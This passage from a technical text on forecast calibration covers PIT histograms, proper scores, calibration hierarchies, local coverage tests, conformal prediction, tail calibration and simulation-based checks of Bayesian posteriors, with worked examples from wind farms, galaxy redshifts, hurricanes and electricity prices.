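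Real economic forecasts show a similar pattern. Pohle found no sign of miscalibration in average forecasts of growth and inflation from the US Survey of Professional Forecasters, but the forecasts were much less accurate for the next quarter than for the current one because of a loss of discrimination. Pohle applied the formula only to single numbers and quantiles. Its terms are much harder to estimate for whole distributions, because few cases share the same stated distribution.

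### A simulation and a wind farm

Gneiting and colleagues' simulation of 10,000 cases included the climatological forecaster and two forecasters whose individual forecasts are all wrong but whose errors cancel when pooled.

| Forecaster | Coverage of 50% interval | Coverage of 90% interval | Width of 90% interval | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 51.2% | 90.0% | 3.29 | 1.41 |
| Climatological | 51.3% | 90.7% | 4.65 | 1.75 |
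| Unfocused | 50.1% | 90.1% | 3.68 | 1.53 |
| Hamill's | 50.9% | 89.5% | 3.62 | 1.52 |

Coverage is near nominal for all four forecasters. At the 50% level, it is slightly closer to nominal for the unfocused forecaster than for the ideal one. The ideal forecaster has the narrowest intervals and the best log score, and the climatological forecaster has the widest intervals and the worst log score.

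Gneiting and colleagues also tested three methods of forecasting wind speed two hours ahead at the Stateline wind energy centre, on the Oregon–Washington border. They made 5,136 forecasts with each method between May and November 2003. The persistence method starts from the guess that wind speed will stay the same. It adds each of that guess's 19 most recent errors to the latest wind speed, which gives a forecast of 19 points. The autoregressive method fits a statistical model to recent wind speeds at the site. The regime-switching method also uses readings from two nearby weather towers and fits separate models for different wind conditions.

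The persistence forecast is a set of points, which has no density, so the log score doesn't apply to it. Gneiting and colleagues ranked the methods by the continuous ranked probability score, which is the average distance between a draw from the forecast and the outcome, minus half the average distance between two draws. Like the log score, it is proper, and its units here are metres per second. For a single-number forecast, it equals the absolute error.

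| Method | Coverage, 50% | Coverage, 90% | Width, 50% | Width, 90% | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persistence | 50.9% | 89.2% | 2.63 | 7.51 | 1.20 |
| Autoregressive | 55.6% | 90.4% | 2.74 | 6.55 | 1.12 |
| Regime-switching | 51.2% | 88.4% | 2.20 | 5.31 | 0.97 |

The regime-switching method ranks last by coverage at the 90% level, but it has the best score by a wide margin and had the best score in each of the seven months. The persistence method has the worst score because it uses the least information, even though its coverage is nearly nominal at both levels.

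The width of one interval is a poor measure of sharpness. The persistence method is sharper than the autoregressive one at the 50% level but much less sharp at the 90% level. Gneiting and colleagues end their paper by calling for routine assessment of sharpness, especially when ranking forecasters. They note that earlier comparisons relied on PIT values and the accuracy of central guesses.

### One distribution for every galaxy

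Astronomers have deliberately used the climatological forecast to test their evaluation methods. The Vera C. Rubin Observatory will photograph far more galaxies than anyone can measure precise redshifts for, so its scientists need methods that estimate a redshift distribution for each galaxy from its brightness in six colour bands. *Evaluation of probabilistic photometric redshift estimation approaches* (Schmidt, Malz et al., 2021) compared eleven such methods on 399,356 simulated galaxies. It also included a control called trainZ, which ignores the colours and gives every galaxy the redshift distribution of the training set.

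trainZ beat all eleven real methods on the tests of PIT values. For example, a calibrated method should have PIT values below 0.0001 or above 0.9999 for 0.02% of galaxies. trainZ had exactly 0.02%, while seven of the real methods had more than 1%.

Schmidt and colleagues also used a score called the conditional density estimate loss. For each galaxy, it is the integral of the squared stated density minus twice the density at the true redshift, and lower is again better. trainZ scored the worst of the twelve methods, −0.83, and FlexZBoost scored the best, −10.60.

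For an auto-calibrated method, this loss also measures only sharpness, by the same argument as for the log score. A flat distribution of width w would score −1/w, so trainZ's −0.83 corresponds to spreading the probability evenly over a redshift range of 1.2, when the simulated galaxies ranged from 0 to 2. FlexZBoost's −10.60 corresponds to a range of 0.09. FlexZBoost isn't calibrated, since 2% of its PIT values were in the extreme tails, a hundred times too many. Its first place is also less impressive because it tunes its forecasts to this loss. But the gap is so large that FlexZBoost is clearly the better choice for estimating a particular galaxy's redshift.

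Some studies need only the overall distribution of redshifts. Schmidt and colleagues point out that trainZ is the best possible method for these studies if the training set is representative, because colours would only add noise.

The control's success depends on that representative training set. In *Diagnosing the Effects of Spectroscopic Training Set Imperfection on Photometric Redshift Performance*, Crafford, Malz and colleagues (2026) removed many of the more distant galaxies from the training set, as happens in real surveys. trainZ then gave redshifts that were too low, and its PIT values shifted markedly towards 1.

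Crafford and colleagues drew their galaxies from a known probability model, so they could compare each stated distribution with the true one. trainZ did worse than the real methods on Kullback-Leibler divergence and several other measures, but slightly better on the largest gap between the stated and true cumulative distributions. This is probably because a narrow forecast that misses slightly barely overlaps a narrow true distribution, so its largest gap is close to the maximum of 1, while a very broad forecast has only a moderate gap. A forecast that uses no information can therefore score better on some measures even when the true distributions are known.

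### Maximising sharpness subject to calibration

Gneiting and colleagues propose choosing between forecasters by maximising sharpness subject to calibration. They conjectured that a forecaster who does this is an ideal forecaster. They also gave a weaker version, in which any sufficiently calibrated forecaster is at least as spread out as the ideal one. This depends on what "sufficiently calibrated" means, and they showed that uniform PIT values are not enough.

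In their counterexample, with numbers added, the outcome follows a normal distribution with mean 0. Its standard deviation is 1 on half of all days, the rough ones, and 0.25 on the other half, the calm ones. On rough days, a forecaster states an equal mixture of two normal distributions with standard deviations of 1 and 0.5, and on calm days the same mixture at half the scale. These forecasts are too narrow on rough days and too wide on calm ones, but the errors cancel exactly, so the pooled PIT values are uniform. The forecasts have an average variance of 0.39, compared with 0.53 for the ideal forecasts.

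Pal (2009), in *On a conjectured sharpness principle for probabilistic forecasting with calibration*, offered a proof that forecasters with uniform PIT values can't have a lower average variance than the ideal forecaster, but the counterexample contradicts it. The proof treats a PIT value as if it gave no information about which case it came from. In the counterexample it does, because extreme PIT values come mostly from rough days.

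Measuring sharpness by entropy removes this counterexample, but the rule can still rank a worse forecaster above the ideal one. The two mixtures have a higher mean entropy than the ideal forecasts, but the reservoir manager's forecasts, which also gave uniform PIT values, have a lower one. Their entropy is 1 nat, against 1.31 for the distributions that the changes in water level actually follow. The rule therefore ranks the manager first, as calibrated and sharper than ideal. The log score, for which lower is better, ranks the two correctly, at 1.5 for the manager and 1.31 for the ideal forecaster.

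The rule that the sharpest calibrated forecaster scores best does hold under auto-calibration, which Pohle says Tsyplakov proved in 2011. The proof is short if entropy measures sharpness and the log score measures quality. An auto-calibrated forecaster's expected score then equals the mean entropy of its forecasts, so the sharpest such forecaster has the best score.

Real forecasters are never exactly auto-calibrated, and the rule gives little guidance on choosing between two who both fall short. Applying it strictly also leads to a poor choice in the normal example, because it means keeping the climatological forecaster and rejecting the one who knows m but states a standard deviation of 2. The rejected forecaster has the better score and could lower it to 1.42 just by halving the stated standard deviation, whereas the climatological forecaster can't get below 1.77 without learning something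 about m.

This is a reason to rank forecasters by a proper score and then correct the calibration of the best one. Pion and Vazquez (2025) give an example in *Design-marginal calibration of Gaussian process predictive distributions*. They used Gaussian processes, a statistical method for interpolating between known values, to predict a standard test function from 150 points. The usual way of fitting the model gave accurate central predictions but poorly calibrated distributions. Two methods of adjusting the distributions afterwards brought the PIT values on 1,500 new points closer to uniform without making the central predictions less accurate.

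Such corrections require a record of past errors, and they work only if those errors continue. Pohle doubts that many forecasters keep one, and warns that changes in the economy can make an old correction wrong. A test function never changes, so correcting forecasts of it is much easier than correcting forecasts of inflation.

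## Calibration on average and calibration case by case

Coverage and PIT histograms pool many cases, so errors in one case can cancel errors in another. The meteorologist Hamill constructed a forecaster to show how completely they can cancel. In the normal example, where the outcome follows N(m, 1), a senior forecaster assigns each day's forecast to one of three students, picked at random. All three know m. One centres the forecast 0.5 too high and another 0.5 too low, both with the correct standard deviation of 1. The third centres it correctly but states a standard deviation of 1.3.

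| Student | Outcomes below the stated 10th percentile | Outcomes above the stated 90th percentile | Coverage of 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre 0.5 too high | 21.7% | 3.7% | 85.8% |
| Centre 0.5 too low | 3.7% | 21.7% | 85.8% |
| Standard deviation 1.3 | 4.8% | 4.8% | 96.8% |
| All three pooled | 10.1% | 10.1% | 89.4% |

No student is calibrated, but Gneiting and colleagues calculate that the cumulative curve of the pooled PIT values stays within 0.0032 of the diagonal. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov band is wider than that with fewer than about 180,000 cases.

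Sorting the forecasts by their stated standard deviation reveals the problem much sooner, and it doesn't require knowing that the students exist. Forecasts with a stated standard deviation of 1 have 85.8% coverage at the 90% level, and about 440 of them would usually be enough to detect the shortfall.

### A forecaster who is exactly uniform and always wrong

Hamill's forecaster narrowly fails the PIT check, but the unfocused forecaster of Gneiting and colleagues passes it exactly. This forecaster knows m but tosses a coin each day. After heads, the stated distribution is an equal mixture of N(m, 1) and N(m + 1, 1), and after tails it is an equal mixture of N(m, 1) and N(m − 1, 1). Every forecast is too wide and is centred 0.5 away from m.

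To see why the PIT values are uniform, set m = 0, since m only shifts everything along. After heads, an outcome x has the PIT value

p = ½Φ(x) + ½Φ(x − 1).

The tails forecast has the same shape but sits one unit lower, so its PIT value is p at the outcome x − 1. Outcomes follow N(0, 1) whatever the coin shows, so the share of PIT values at or below p is Φ(x) after heads and Φ(x − 1) after tails. Heads and tails are equally likely, so the overall share is ½Φ(x) + ½Φ(x − 1), which equals p.

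The central 90% interval even has 90% coverage after heads and after tails separately, but the misses are not split evenly between the two sides. After heads, 9% of outcomes lie below the interval and 1% above it, instead of 5% each. Someone who sets reserves by the lower limit would run short almost twice as often as planned on those days.

The unfocused forecaster fails a different check, which compares the average probability the forecasts give to outcomes above some threshold with how often such outcomes occur. This forecaster gives outcomes above 3 an average probability of 2.9%, but they occur 1.7% of the time. A forecaster is marginally calibrated if the two values match at every threshold.

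### The hierarchy

Gneiting and Resin rank such conditions by strength. The strongest is auto-calibration, which linked the log score to entropy in the previous section.

| Condition | What must hold |
|---|---|
| Auto-calibration | Among cases with the same stated distribution, outcomes follow that distribution |
| Threshold calibration | For every threshold, among cases where the forecast gave the same probability to values at or below it, outcomes fall there that often |
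| Quantile calibration | For every p, among cases with the same stated p-quantile, a share p of outcomes falls at or below it |
| Uniform PIT values | Over all cases pooled, a share p of outcomes falls at or below the stated p-quantile, for every p |
| Marginal calibration | Over all cases pooled, the average stated probability of values at or below any threshold equals their frequency |

Auto-calibration implies all the other kinds of calibration. For continuous forecasts that share the same range of possible values, Gneiting and Resin show that threshold and quantile calibration are equivalent and that both imply the two pooled conditions, marginal calibration and uniform PIT values. Neither pooled condition implies the other. The unfocused forecaster has uniform PIT values but is not marginally calibrated, while the sign-reversed forecaster, who states N(−m, 1), is marginally calibrated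 but does not have uniform PIT values.

Forecasts can pass both pooled checks without being calibrated case by case. Gneiting and Resin prove this with an example, adapted here to a courier. Parcels take up to three days, and within each day all arrival times are equally likely. The courier issues three different forecasts, each for a third of the parcels.

| Forecast | Stated chance of day 1, 2, 3 | Actual frequency of day 1, 2, 3 |
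|---|---|---|
| Early | 50%, 25%, 25% | 50%, 10%, 40% |
| Middle | 25%, 50%, 25% | 10%, 80%, 10% |
| Late | 25%, 25%, 50% | 40%, 10%, 50% |

Each column of percentages averages to a third, so the courier is marginally calibrated. The PIT values are also uniform. For example, PIT values up to 0.25 cover the first half of day 1 in the early forecast and all of day 1 in the other two. Parcels arrive in those periods 25%, 10% and 40% of the time, which averages 25%. But the courier is not threshold calibrated. The early forecast gives a 62.5% chance of arrival within a day and a half, and 55% of those parcels arrive by then. A customer who gets the late forecast and goes out on day 1 misses the parcel 40% of the time, although the forecast probability is 25%.

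Resin and colleagues show the difference between the next two levels with a forecaster who passes the threshold and quantile checks but is not auto-calibrated. The forecaster has six possible forecasts for three ordered outcomes. One forecast gives the outcomes probabilities of 60%, 20% and 20%, but when it is made, they occur 60%, 30% and 10% of the time. The checks don't detect this error because other forecasts that give the same probability at a given threshold offset it.

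The stronger conditions are harder to check. Resin and colleagues call auto-calibration very difficult, if not impossible, to check for quantities on a scale, because two cases rarely share exactly the same stated distribution. They recommend combining different kinds of checks. The examples so far support that advice, since each forecaster who passed one check despite flawed forecasts failed another that was almost as easy to run.

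### Information the forecaster ignored

A forecaster can be auto-calibrated and still ignore relevant facts. The climatological forecaster is auto-calibrated, but its 90% regions cover 98% of outcomes on days when m is 0 and 63% on days when m is 2. A user who knows m can tell in advance when the regions will be unreliable.

A stricter requirement is that the outcomes follow the stated distribution among all cases with the same inputs x, where x is everything known about the case. Dey, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Conditionally Calibrated Predictive Distributions by Probability-Probability Map*, call this individual or conditional calibration. They give examples from medicine, where a patient wants to know how well a drug works for people like them, and from fairness, where a model might overstate risks for one group and understate them for another.

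Gneiting and Resin leave out the forecaster's inputs, following Dawid's principle that one should judge a forecaster only on the forecasts and the outcomes. The principle lets us judge an expert who can't say what the forecasts are based on, or a company that won't disclose it. It also allows a forecaster who knows very little to count as perfectly calibrated.

Zhao and colleagues prove that the usual checks cannot detect when a forecaster ignores information. Let g(x) be the information the forecaster uses, such as two of ten measurements, a weighted sum of all ten, or nothing. If the forecaster always states the true distribution of outcomes given g(x), the PIT values are uniform. Among cases with the same g(x), the outcomes are random draws from the stated distribution, so their PIT values are uniform, and they remain uniform when all cases are pooled. The same argument works for HPD values.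 The forecaster is also auto-calibrated, so neither more data nor any other calibration check that uses only forecasts and outcomes can reveal the ignored information. This is how trainZ, which gave every galaxy the same redshift distribution, could beat eleven real methods on PIT tests.

### A local coverage test

A check has to use the inputs to detect ignored information. If we had many outcomes with the same x, we could draw a PIT histogram for that x alone. Zhao and colleagues show that those PIT values are uniform if and only if the stated distribution is correct at that x. HPD values are also uniform when the stated distribution is correct, but a wrong distribution can give uniform HPD values too.

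Usually there is at most one outcome for any x, so Zhao and colleagues borrow strength from similar cases by regression. Their local coverage test works as follows:

1. Take test cases that played no part in fitting the model, and compute each one's PIT value.
2. Choose a grid of levels p. At each level, mark a case 1 if its PIT value is below p and 0 otherwise.
3. Train a regression method to predict the mark from x. Its prediction, r(p, x), estimates how often PIT values fall below p for cases like x. For a correct forecast, it should be close to p.
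4. At the x of interest, average the squared gap (r(p, x) − p)² over the grid. Call the result T(x).
5. Replace all the PIT values with uniform random numbers, and repeat steps 2 to 4. Do this many times to learn how large T(x) gets by chance.
6. The p-value at x is the share of simulated T(x) values that exceed the real one.

Averaging T(x) over all the test cases gives a global coverage test, which checks whether the model is wrong anywhere. Zhao and colleagues advise running this test first and looking for where the model is wrong only if the test rejects it. Testing many locations at once also requires a correction for false alarms.

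They tried this on a model with a missing variable. Two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each follow N(0, 1) with a correlation of 0.8, and the outcome follows N(x₁ + x₂, 1). They trained one model on x₁ alone and another on both inputs, with 10,000 training cases, and checked each on 200 test points. The PIT histograms of both models looked uniform, but the global coverage test gave a p-value of 0.004 for the model without x₂ and 0.894 for the full one.

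Without x₂, the best possible forecast is N(1.8x₁, 1.36). At x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1, the outcome exceeds the median of that forecast 84% of the time, and the 90% region covers 82% of outcomes. Where x₂ equals 0.8x₁, the forecast has the right centre but is slightly too wide, so the 90% region covers 94.5% of outcomes. The local p-values followed this pattern, being large near the line x₂ = 0.8x₁ and falling with distance from it.

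In another experiment, the model had to infer a galaxy's orientation from a simulated image. About 90% of the galaxies were nearly round and 10% were elongated. The model that Zhao and colleagues selected for its good average loss fitted the round galaxies well but was severely biased for the elongated ones.

Zhao and colleagues found that the test's power depends on how accurate its regression is. The test also detects only errors related to the inputs it is given, so the faulty model would have passed if the test had used x₁ alone.

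### What conformal prediction guarantees

Conformal prediction is a popular way to get intervals with guaranteed coverage from any model, however poor. Suppose the engineer sets aside 99 past repairs that played no part in forming the forecasts, and records how far each central guess missed. The interval for the next repair is the new guess plus or minus the 90th smallest miss. If the order of the repairs carries no information, the new miss is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, just as the truth is equally likely to take any rank within a perfect ensemble. The new miss is therefore among the 90 smallest, and the interval contains the truth, with probability 90/100.

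The argument assumes that the cases are exchangeable, which fails if, say, the new machines are harder to repair than the old ones. It makes no assumptions about the shape of the errors or the quality of the guesses. The 90% is an average over all repairs and, as Dey and colleagues note, is not guaranteed for a repair with particular features.

Suppose half the repairs are routine, with errors that have a standard deviation of 1 week, and half are complex, with a standard deviation of 3 weeks. With a long record, the margin for a 90% interval is 3.8 weeks, which covers practically all the routine repairs but only 80% of the complex ones. Calculating a separate margin for each group solves the problem, as long as each group has enough past cases (at least nine for a 90% interval). But splitting the repairs further by site, season and the age of the machine can eventually put every repair in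 a group of its own, with no past cases from which to calculate a margin.

Without further assumptions, no method can usefully guarantee 90% coverage at every exact machine age. Suppose a method had this guarantee whatever the true distribution. Now imagine a world identical to the real one, except that repairs take 500 weeks for machines within a few minutes of one particular age. The past records almost certainly contain no such machine, so they look the same in both worlds, and the method gives the same interval. For the guarantee to hold in the second world, the interval at that age must include 500 weeks at least about 90% of the time. The same is true of 5,000 weeks or any other number, so the guarantee can hold only if the intervals are usually unlimited.

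Useful claims about individual cases therefore require the assumption that similar cases behave similarly. The regression in the local coverage test relies on that assumption. Some newer conformal methods adapt their intervals to the inputs, but Dey and colleagues warn that how well these intervals cover individual cases is difficult to check in practice.

### Correcting forecasts locally

The regression that finds a local error can also correct it. If 20% of outcomes in cases like this one fell below the stated 10th percentile, the corrected forecast should give that range a probability of 20%. Dey and colleagues do this at every level. Let G(p | x) be the share of PIT values at or below p among cases with inputs x. Their corrected version of the stated distribution F(y | x) is

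G(F(y | x) | x).

By definition, this is the share of outcomes at or below y in such cases, so the correction would be perfect if G were known exactly. In the galaxy application, the correction recovered redshift distributions with several peaks.

In practice, one must estimate G, and the tails have the least data. Cucuzzella, Izbicki and Lee (2026), in *Trustworthy Predictive Distributions for Tail Events with Semiparametric Diagnostic Transport Maps*, restrict G to a two-parameter family of curves and use a neural network to compute the parameters from the inputs. They applied this method to the US National Hurricane Center's 24-hour forecasts of storm strength, starting from a normal distribution with a fixed spread. They learned the correction from Atlantic storms of 2000–2015 and tested it on 95 storms from 2016–2022.

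The unrestricted version of G raised the typical error of the central forecast from 12.11 to 12.96 knots, while the two-parameter version lowered it to 12.05. The continuous ranked probability score improved only from 6.72 to 6.65. With so few storms, gains of that size could be due to chance. A version of the score that counts only the top 5% of errors improved more, from 0.28 to 0.23. For hurricanes of categories 3 to 5, this score fell from 0.52 to 0.43, a reduction of about 17%. The paper reports 20.9%, apparently because it divided by the new score instead of the old one.

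Cucuzzella and colleagues warn that a correction can make a forecast worse if it leaves out an input that mattered to the original forecaster. The Hurricane Center's forecasters weigh many sources, and the correction used 14 predictors.

### Calibration in the tails

For a flood defence or a bank, the cases that matter most are those with extreme outcomes. Allen, Koh and colleagues (2024), in *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts*, break calibration in the tails into two parts. Occurrence concerns how often outcomes exceed a high threshold t, compared with the average probability that the forecasts gave to this. Severity concerns how far they exceed it. For each outcome y above t, one computes an excess PIT value,

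(F(y) − F(t)) / (1 − F(t)),

the probability that the forecast gave to values up to y, given that the threshold is exceeded. These values should be uniform. If the engineer's threshold is 20 weeks and a repair takes 23, then F(20) = 0.95 and F(23) = 0.996, and the excess PIT value is about 0.92. Allen and colleagues define tail calibration as what happens when t approaches the largest possible outcome, but any real check has to stop at some finite threshold.

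Auto-calibration implies calibration in the tails, but uniform PIT values do not. For example, the unfocused forecaster, whose PIT values are uniform, overstates the frequency of outcomes above 3 by a factor of 1.7 and of outcomes above 5 by a factor of 3.4.

A forecast can be right on average about how often a threshold is exceeded (occurrence) but badly wrong about by how much (severity). In an example from Allen and colleagues, recast here as insurance, each client's claims follow an exponential distribution with the client's own mean. For each client, the insurer states an exponential distribution with a mean drawn independently from the same population. On average, the insurer gives the right probability of a claim exceeding any threshold. But very large claims come mostly from clients with large means, and the insurer doesn't know which clients those are, so the excess PIT values for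 those claims pile up near 1.

Proper scores also can't reliably distinguish the true distribution from one with the wrong tail, because the difference in expected score can be arbitrarily small. Allen and colleagues build on this earlier result.

Wessel and Allen (2026), in *Towards Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasts for Events of Interest via Outcome-Conditional Recalibration*, found the same gap between the tails and the rest in a neural network's day-ahead forecasts of hourly German electricity prices. These prices sometimes go below zero when supply exceeds demand. For 2019 and 2020, the network's calibration error, based on squared gaps between the PIT curve and the diagonal, was 0.0009 over all hours but 0.0611 for the excess PIT values of negative prices. The network gave negative prices about the right probability but tended to overstate how far below zero they would fall.

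A standard correction based on pooled PIT values left the error for negative prices at 0.0636. Wessel and Allen instead corrected the forecasts separately within each price range, then rescaled each range's probability to match how often prices fell in it. That reduced the error for negative prices to 0.0051 and the overall error to 0.0004. The continuous ranked probability score got slightly worse, from 2.65 to 2.70 euros per megawatt-hour.

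Another approach is to penalise errors in the tails while training the model. Wessel, Schillinger and colleagues (2025) tried this on British wind speeds in *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models*. With ordinary training, none of their three types of model was calibrated for extreme winds, and more flexible models did no better. The penalty improved forecasts of extreme winds but worsened forecasts of common ones. A model that contained the true distribution would not face this trade-off, but real models rarely contain it.

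### Judging only the extreme cases

In *Forecaster's Dilemma*, Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) show that the common habit of examining forecasts only after a disaster makes good forecasters look bad. They illustrate the habit with the 2009 earthquake that killed 309 people in the Italian city of L'Aquila. In 2012 a court sentenced six scientists and an official to prison for failing to warn the public. Italy's Supreme Court upheld the scientists' acquittal in 2015.

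In a simulation of 10,000 cases, a perfect forecaster's central guess had an average error of 0.64, and an "extremist" who added 2.5 to every guess had an average error of 2.51. But among the outcomes above 1.64, roughly the top 5%, the extremist's average error was smaller, at 1.16 compared with 1.35 for the perfect forecaster.

Coverage is just as misleading when cases are selected by their outcomes. In the normal example, the ideal forecaster's 90% regions cover only 60% of the highest 5% of outcomes, about the same as the overconfident forecaster who states a standard deviation of 0.5 covers over all cases. Outcomes reach the top 5% partly because m was high and partly because chance pushed them above m, so this selection favours cases where the outcome exceeded m. A forecaster who knows m but adds 2 to every centre covers 93% of those outcomes but only 36% of all outcomes.

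The habit also gives forecasters a reason to exaggerate. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* gives the example of a shop that runs out of strawberries by midday and then asks whether anyone predicted it.

The 2023 paper points out that a forecaster who expects questions only on days when the strawberries run out gains by overstating the chance of a shortage, because nobody checks the forecast if the strawberries last until evening.

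Excess PIT values also use only the cases with extreme outcomes, but they compare each outcome above the threshold with only the part of the stated distribution above it. A correct forecast therefore still gives uniform values. Ordinary coverage and average errors compare the selected outcomes with the whole distribution, so they can make a correct forecast look miscalibrated.

Lerch and colleagues recommend sorting cases by the forecast instead of the outcome. When the forecaster who adds 2 states a high centre, the outcomes fall well below it, so the exaggeration is obvious. The ideal forecaster's 90% regions cover 90% of outcomes on days when m is above 2, and on any other set of days chosen using only what was known beforehand.

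## Checking Bayesian inference against simulated truths

A Bayesian analysis always ends in a stated distribution. The analyst starts with a prior, which is the distribution given to an unknown parameter θ before seeing any data, and a model, which gives the probability of each possible dataset y for each value of θ. Bayes's rule combines them into the posterior, the distribution for θ once the data are known:

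p(θ | y) = p(θ) × p(y | θ) / p(y).

Suppose a chemist wants to know how far a concentration is from its usual value. The chemist's prior is N(0, 1), and the instrument adds an error that also follows N(0, 1). After a reading of y, the posterior is N(y/2, ½). Its standard deviation is 0.71, so the 90% region is y/2 ± 1.16.

Scientists rarely learn the true value of a parameter, so they usually can't check posteriors the way meteorologists check forecasts. But they can choose true values, simulate data from them, and see whether the analysis recovers the chosen values.

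### Why an exact posterior is calibrated

Each simulation draws a true value θ from the prior, then a dataset y from the model with that θ. The probability of the pair is p(θ) × p(y | θ), which by Bayes's rule equals p(y) × p(θ | y). Among simulations that produce a given dataset, the true values are therefore random draws from its exact posterior. PIT values and HPD values computed from that posterior are then uniform, and every credible region has its nominal coverage, whatever the rule for choosing it. The documentation of Stan, a widely used program for Bayesian statistics, gives the same argument.

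If a check on simulated truths fails by more than chance can explain, the software isn't computing the posterior of the model that produced the data. Either the algorithm is inaccurate or somebody made a mistake in coding the model.

Passing guarantees much less. To begin with, coverage is an average over truths drawn from the prior, and it can be very different for any particular truth. The chemist's posterior is exact, yet its 90% regions behave like this:

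| True value | Coverage of the 90% region |
|---|---|
| 0 | 98% |
| 1 | 91% |
| 2 | 63% |
| 3 | 25% |

The prior pulls the posterior towards zero, which raises coverage when the true value is near zero and lowers it when the true value is far away. Coverage is exactly 90% when averaged over true values drawn from the prior.

The check also cannot detect a wrong prior or model, because the simulations use the same assumptions as the analysis. If real concentrations vary twice as much as the chemist's prior allows, the 90% regions cover only 70% of them. The same happens if the instrument's errors are twice as large as the model assumes.

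Drawing the simulated truths from the posterior instead of the prior makes them fit the observed data, but *Approximate posterior recalibration* (Cai, Greengard and colleagues, 2024) shows that exact posteriors then look miscalibrated. If the chemist's real reading was 2, the exact 90% regions cover only 86% of the truths drawn from the posterior for that reading. Adjusting the posterior to fix this would reduce the influence of the prior, which was correct.

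### Simulation-based calibration

A common way to test statistical software is to pick one true value, simulate one dataset and see whether the answer comes out close. *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration* (Talts, Betancourt and colleagues, 2018) uses the chemist's model to show why this fails. Suppose the truth is 0 and the reading is 2.1. The exact posterior is centred on 1.05, about 1.5 standard deviations from the truth. (The paper gives the wrong standard deviation and puts the distance at more than two.) A faulty program that uses variances of 10 instead of 1 would have the same centre but a standard deviation of 2.24, so the truth would be only 0.5 standard deviations away and the faulty program would look better than the correct one.

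Their alternative uses many truths:

1. Draw a true value θ from the prior.
2. Simulate a dataset from the model with that θ.
3. Run the software on the dataset and take L independent draws from the posterior it produces.
4. Record the rank of θ, which is the number of draws below it, from 0 to L.
5. Repeat N times and plot a histogram of the ranks.

If the software is right, all L + 1 ranks are equally likely. The shape of the histogram of ranks means the same as it does for weather ensembles. A model with several parameters needs a separate histogram for each parameter, or for any other single number the analyst cares about, such as the difference between two parameters.

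Cook, Gelman and Rubin had proposed a similar check in 2006. They treated the share of draws below the truth as a PIT value and converted it to a normal z-score, which is infinite whenever the truth lies above or below all the draws. Using ranks instead avoids these infinite scores, which occur in 2% of runs with 100 draws even if the software is perfect.

Many programs produce draws by Markov chain Monte Carlo, a kind of random walk through the posterior in which each draw resembles the previous one. Correlated draws cluster together, so the truth falls outside the cluster too often and the histogram has spikes at its ends. Talts and colleagues therefore thin the draws, keeping every tenth if 1,000 draws hold as much information as 100 independent ones.

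They tried the check on several faulty analyses, with 100 draws per run and usually 10,000 runs. With a correct analysis, each bar of the histogram should hold about 99 runs, give or take 10. In one faulty analysis, they drew the truths from a prior with a standard deviation of 10 but fitted the model with a prior standard deviation of 1, which produced a U-shaped histogram. In another, variational inference, a fast approximation, put the slope of a simple regression line far too low.

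A third test, of a map of HIV prevalence in Kenya fitted with a fast approximation called INLA, was harder to interpret. Each fit took so long that they ran only 1,000. Every bar of the rank histogram stayed within its limits, but the cumulative curve showed slightly too many low ranks. They still considered INLA good enough for Kenya, where prevalence was about 5.4%, but not for a country with a prevalence of 0.1%, where most surveyed households would have no cases.

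Simulations that reveal overly narrow posteriors can also show how much to widen them. Cai and colleagues deliberately made a posterior three times too narrow and searched for the factor that restored coverage, which was between 2.98 and 3.17 depending on the coverage level. They then used variational inference on a standard example that combines results from eight schools. The factor was about 2.4 to 2.6, although the exact posteriors were only about twice as wide as the approximate ones. The extra width compensated for errors in the centres of the approximate posteriors, which varied between datasets.

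### The 2021 benchmark

Many scientific models are simulators, programs that generate data for given parameters but provide no formula for p(y | θ). Researchers can't apply Bayes's rule directly to these models, so they use simulation-based inference, which approximates the posterior from simulated pairs of parameters and data. Some methods train a neural network on many pairs and can then approximate the posterior for any new dataset immediately. Others work only on the observed dataset and must start again for a new one.

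Hermans and colleagues tested both kinds by measuring the expected coverage of highest-density regions, which is their coverage averaged over simulated truths and datasets. This is a special case of simulation-based calibration in which the ranked quantity is the stated density at θ. Their seven benchmarks were a toy problem and simulations of a queue, predators and prey, an epidemic, particle collisions, streams of stars and gravitational waves. They trained on between 1,024 and 131,072 simulations.

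Five reusable networks were trained for each budget. The standard error of the coverage estimate at the 90% level is 1.7 percentage points for each one-off method, which had 300 test cases, and about 0.4 for the reusable networks, which had at least 5,000. The reusable methods took about 200 days of processor time each, and the one-off methods took about 2,800. Some combinations needed too much computation to run.

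Every method was overconfident on at least one benchmark. The problem was worst for one-off methods with small budgets, the setting they were designed for. Large budgets helped but did not guarantee calibration. Hermans and colleagues suggest that methods which work in rounds can reinforce their own errors, because if an early posterior wrongly excludes some values, later rounds don't simulate them and the mistake goes undetected.

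Averaging the posteriors of five networks trained separately on the same simulations gave higher coverage on average than using a single network, though sometimes still too little. In the normal example, where the correct forecast is N(m, 1), if training noise shifts each network's centre by an independent N(0, 1) error, the 90% regions of one network cover 76% of outcomes. The average of very many such networks is N(m, 2), which is wider because their centres differ. Its 90% regions cover 98% of outcomes, so averaging can also make coverage too high.

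Coverage checks have since become routine. *Conservative neural posterior estimation via distributionally robust training* (Laplante, Hikida and colleagues, 2026) describes expected coverage and simulation-based calibration as the two most widely used diagnostics in the field. The overconfidence persists, and Remy and colleagues cite evidence of it in diffusion models (the type of network behind many image generators), which were rarely used in this field in 2021.

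The group behind the benchmark has mostly worked on making posteriors wider. *Towards Reliable Simulation-based Inference* (Delaunoy, 2024), a thesis that appeared online in 2026, covers a training penalty called balancing, its extension to more methods, and Bayesian neural networks. These networks use many plausible settings instead of one, and they reduced overconfidence even with few simulations.

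### The case for conservative posteriors

Like Hermans and colleagues, Delaunoy considers it worse to reject a true theory than to keep a false one, and bases this on Karl Popper's view that scientists can refute theories but never verify them. The mass of dark matter particles, for example, determines whether dark matter is "warm" or "cold", and an overconfident posterior that favours cold dark matter could lead physicists to drop the sterile neutrino, a warm dark matter candidate, without good reason.

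The argument is right that wrongly rejecting a true theory is harder to undo than failing to reject a false one, since people tend to stop looking at theories they believe are refuted. But it assumes that failing to reject a false theory does almost no harm, and we can calculate how much it does. Suppose a scientist uses each of the three forecasters in the normal example and rejects every value outside the 90% region. The table shows how often the scientist rejects the true value and how often they reject a false value 3 units away from it.

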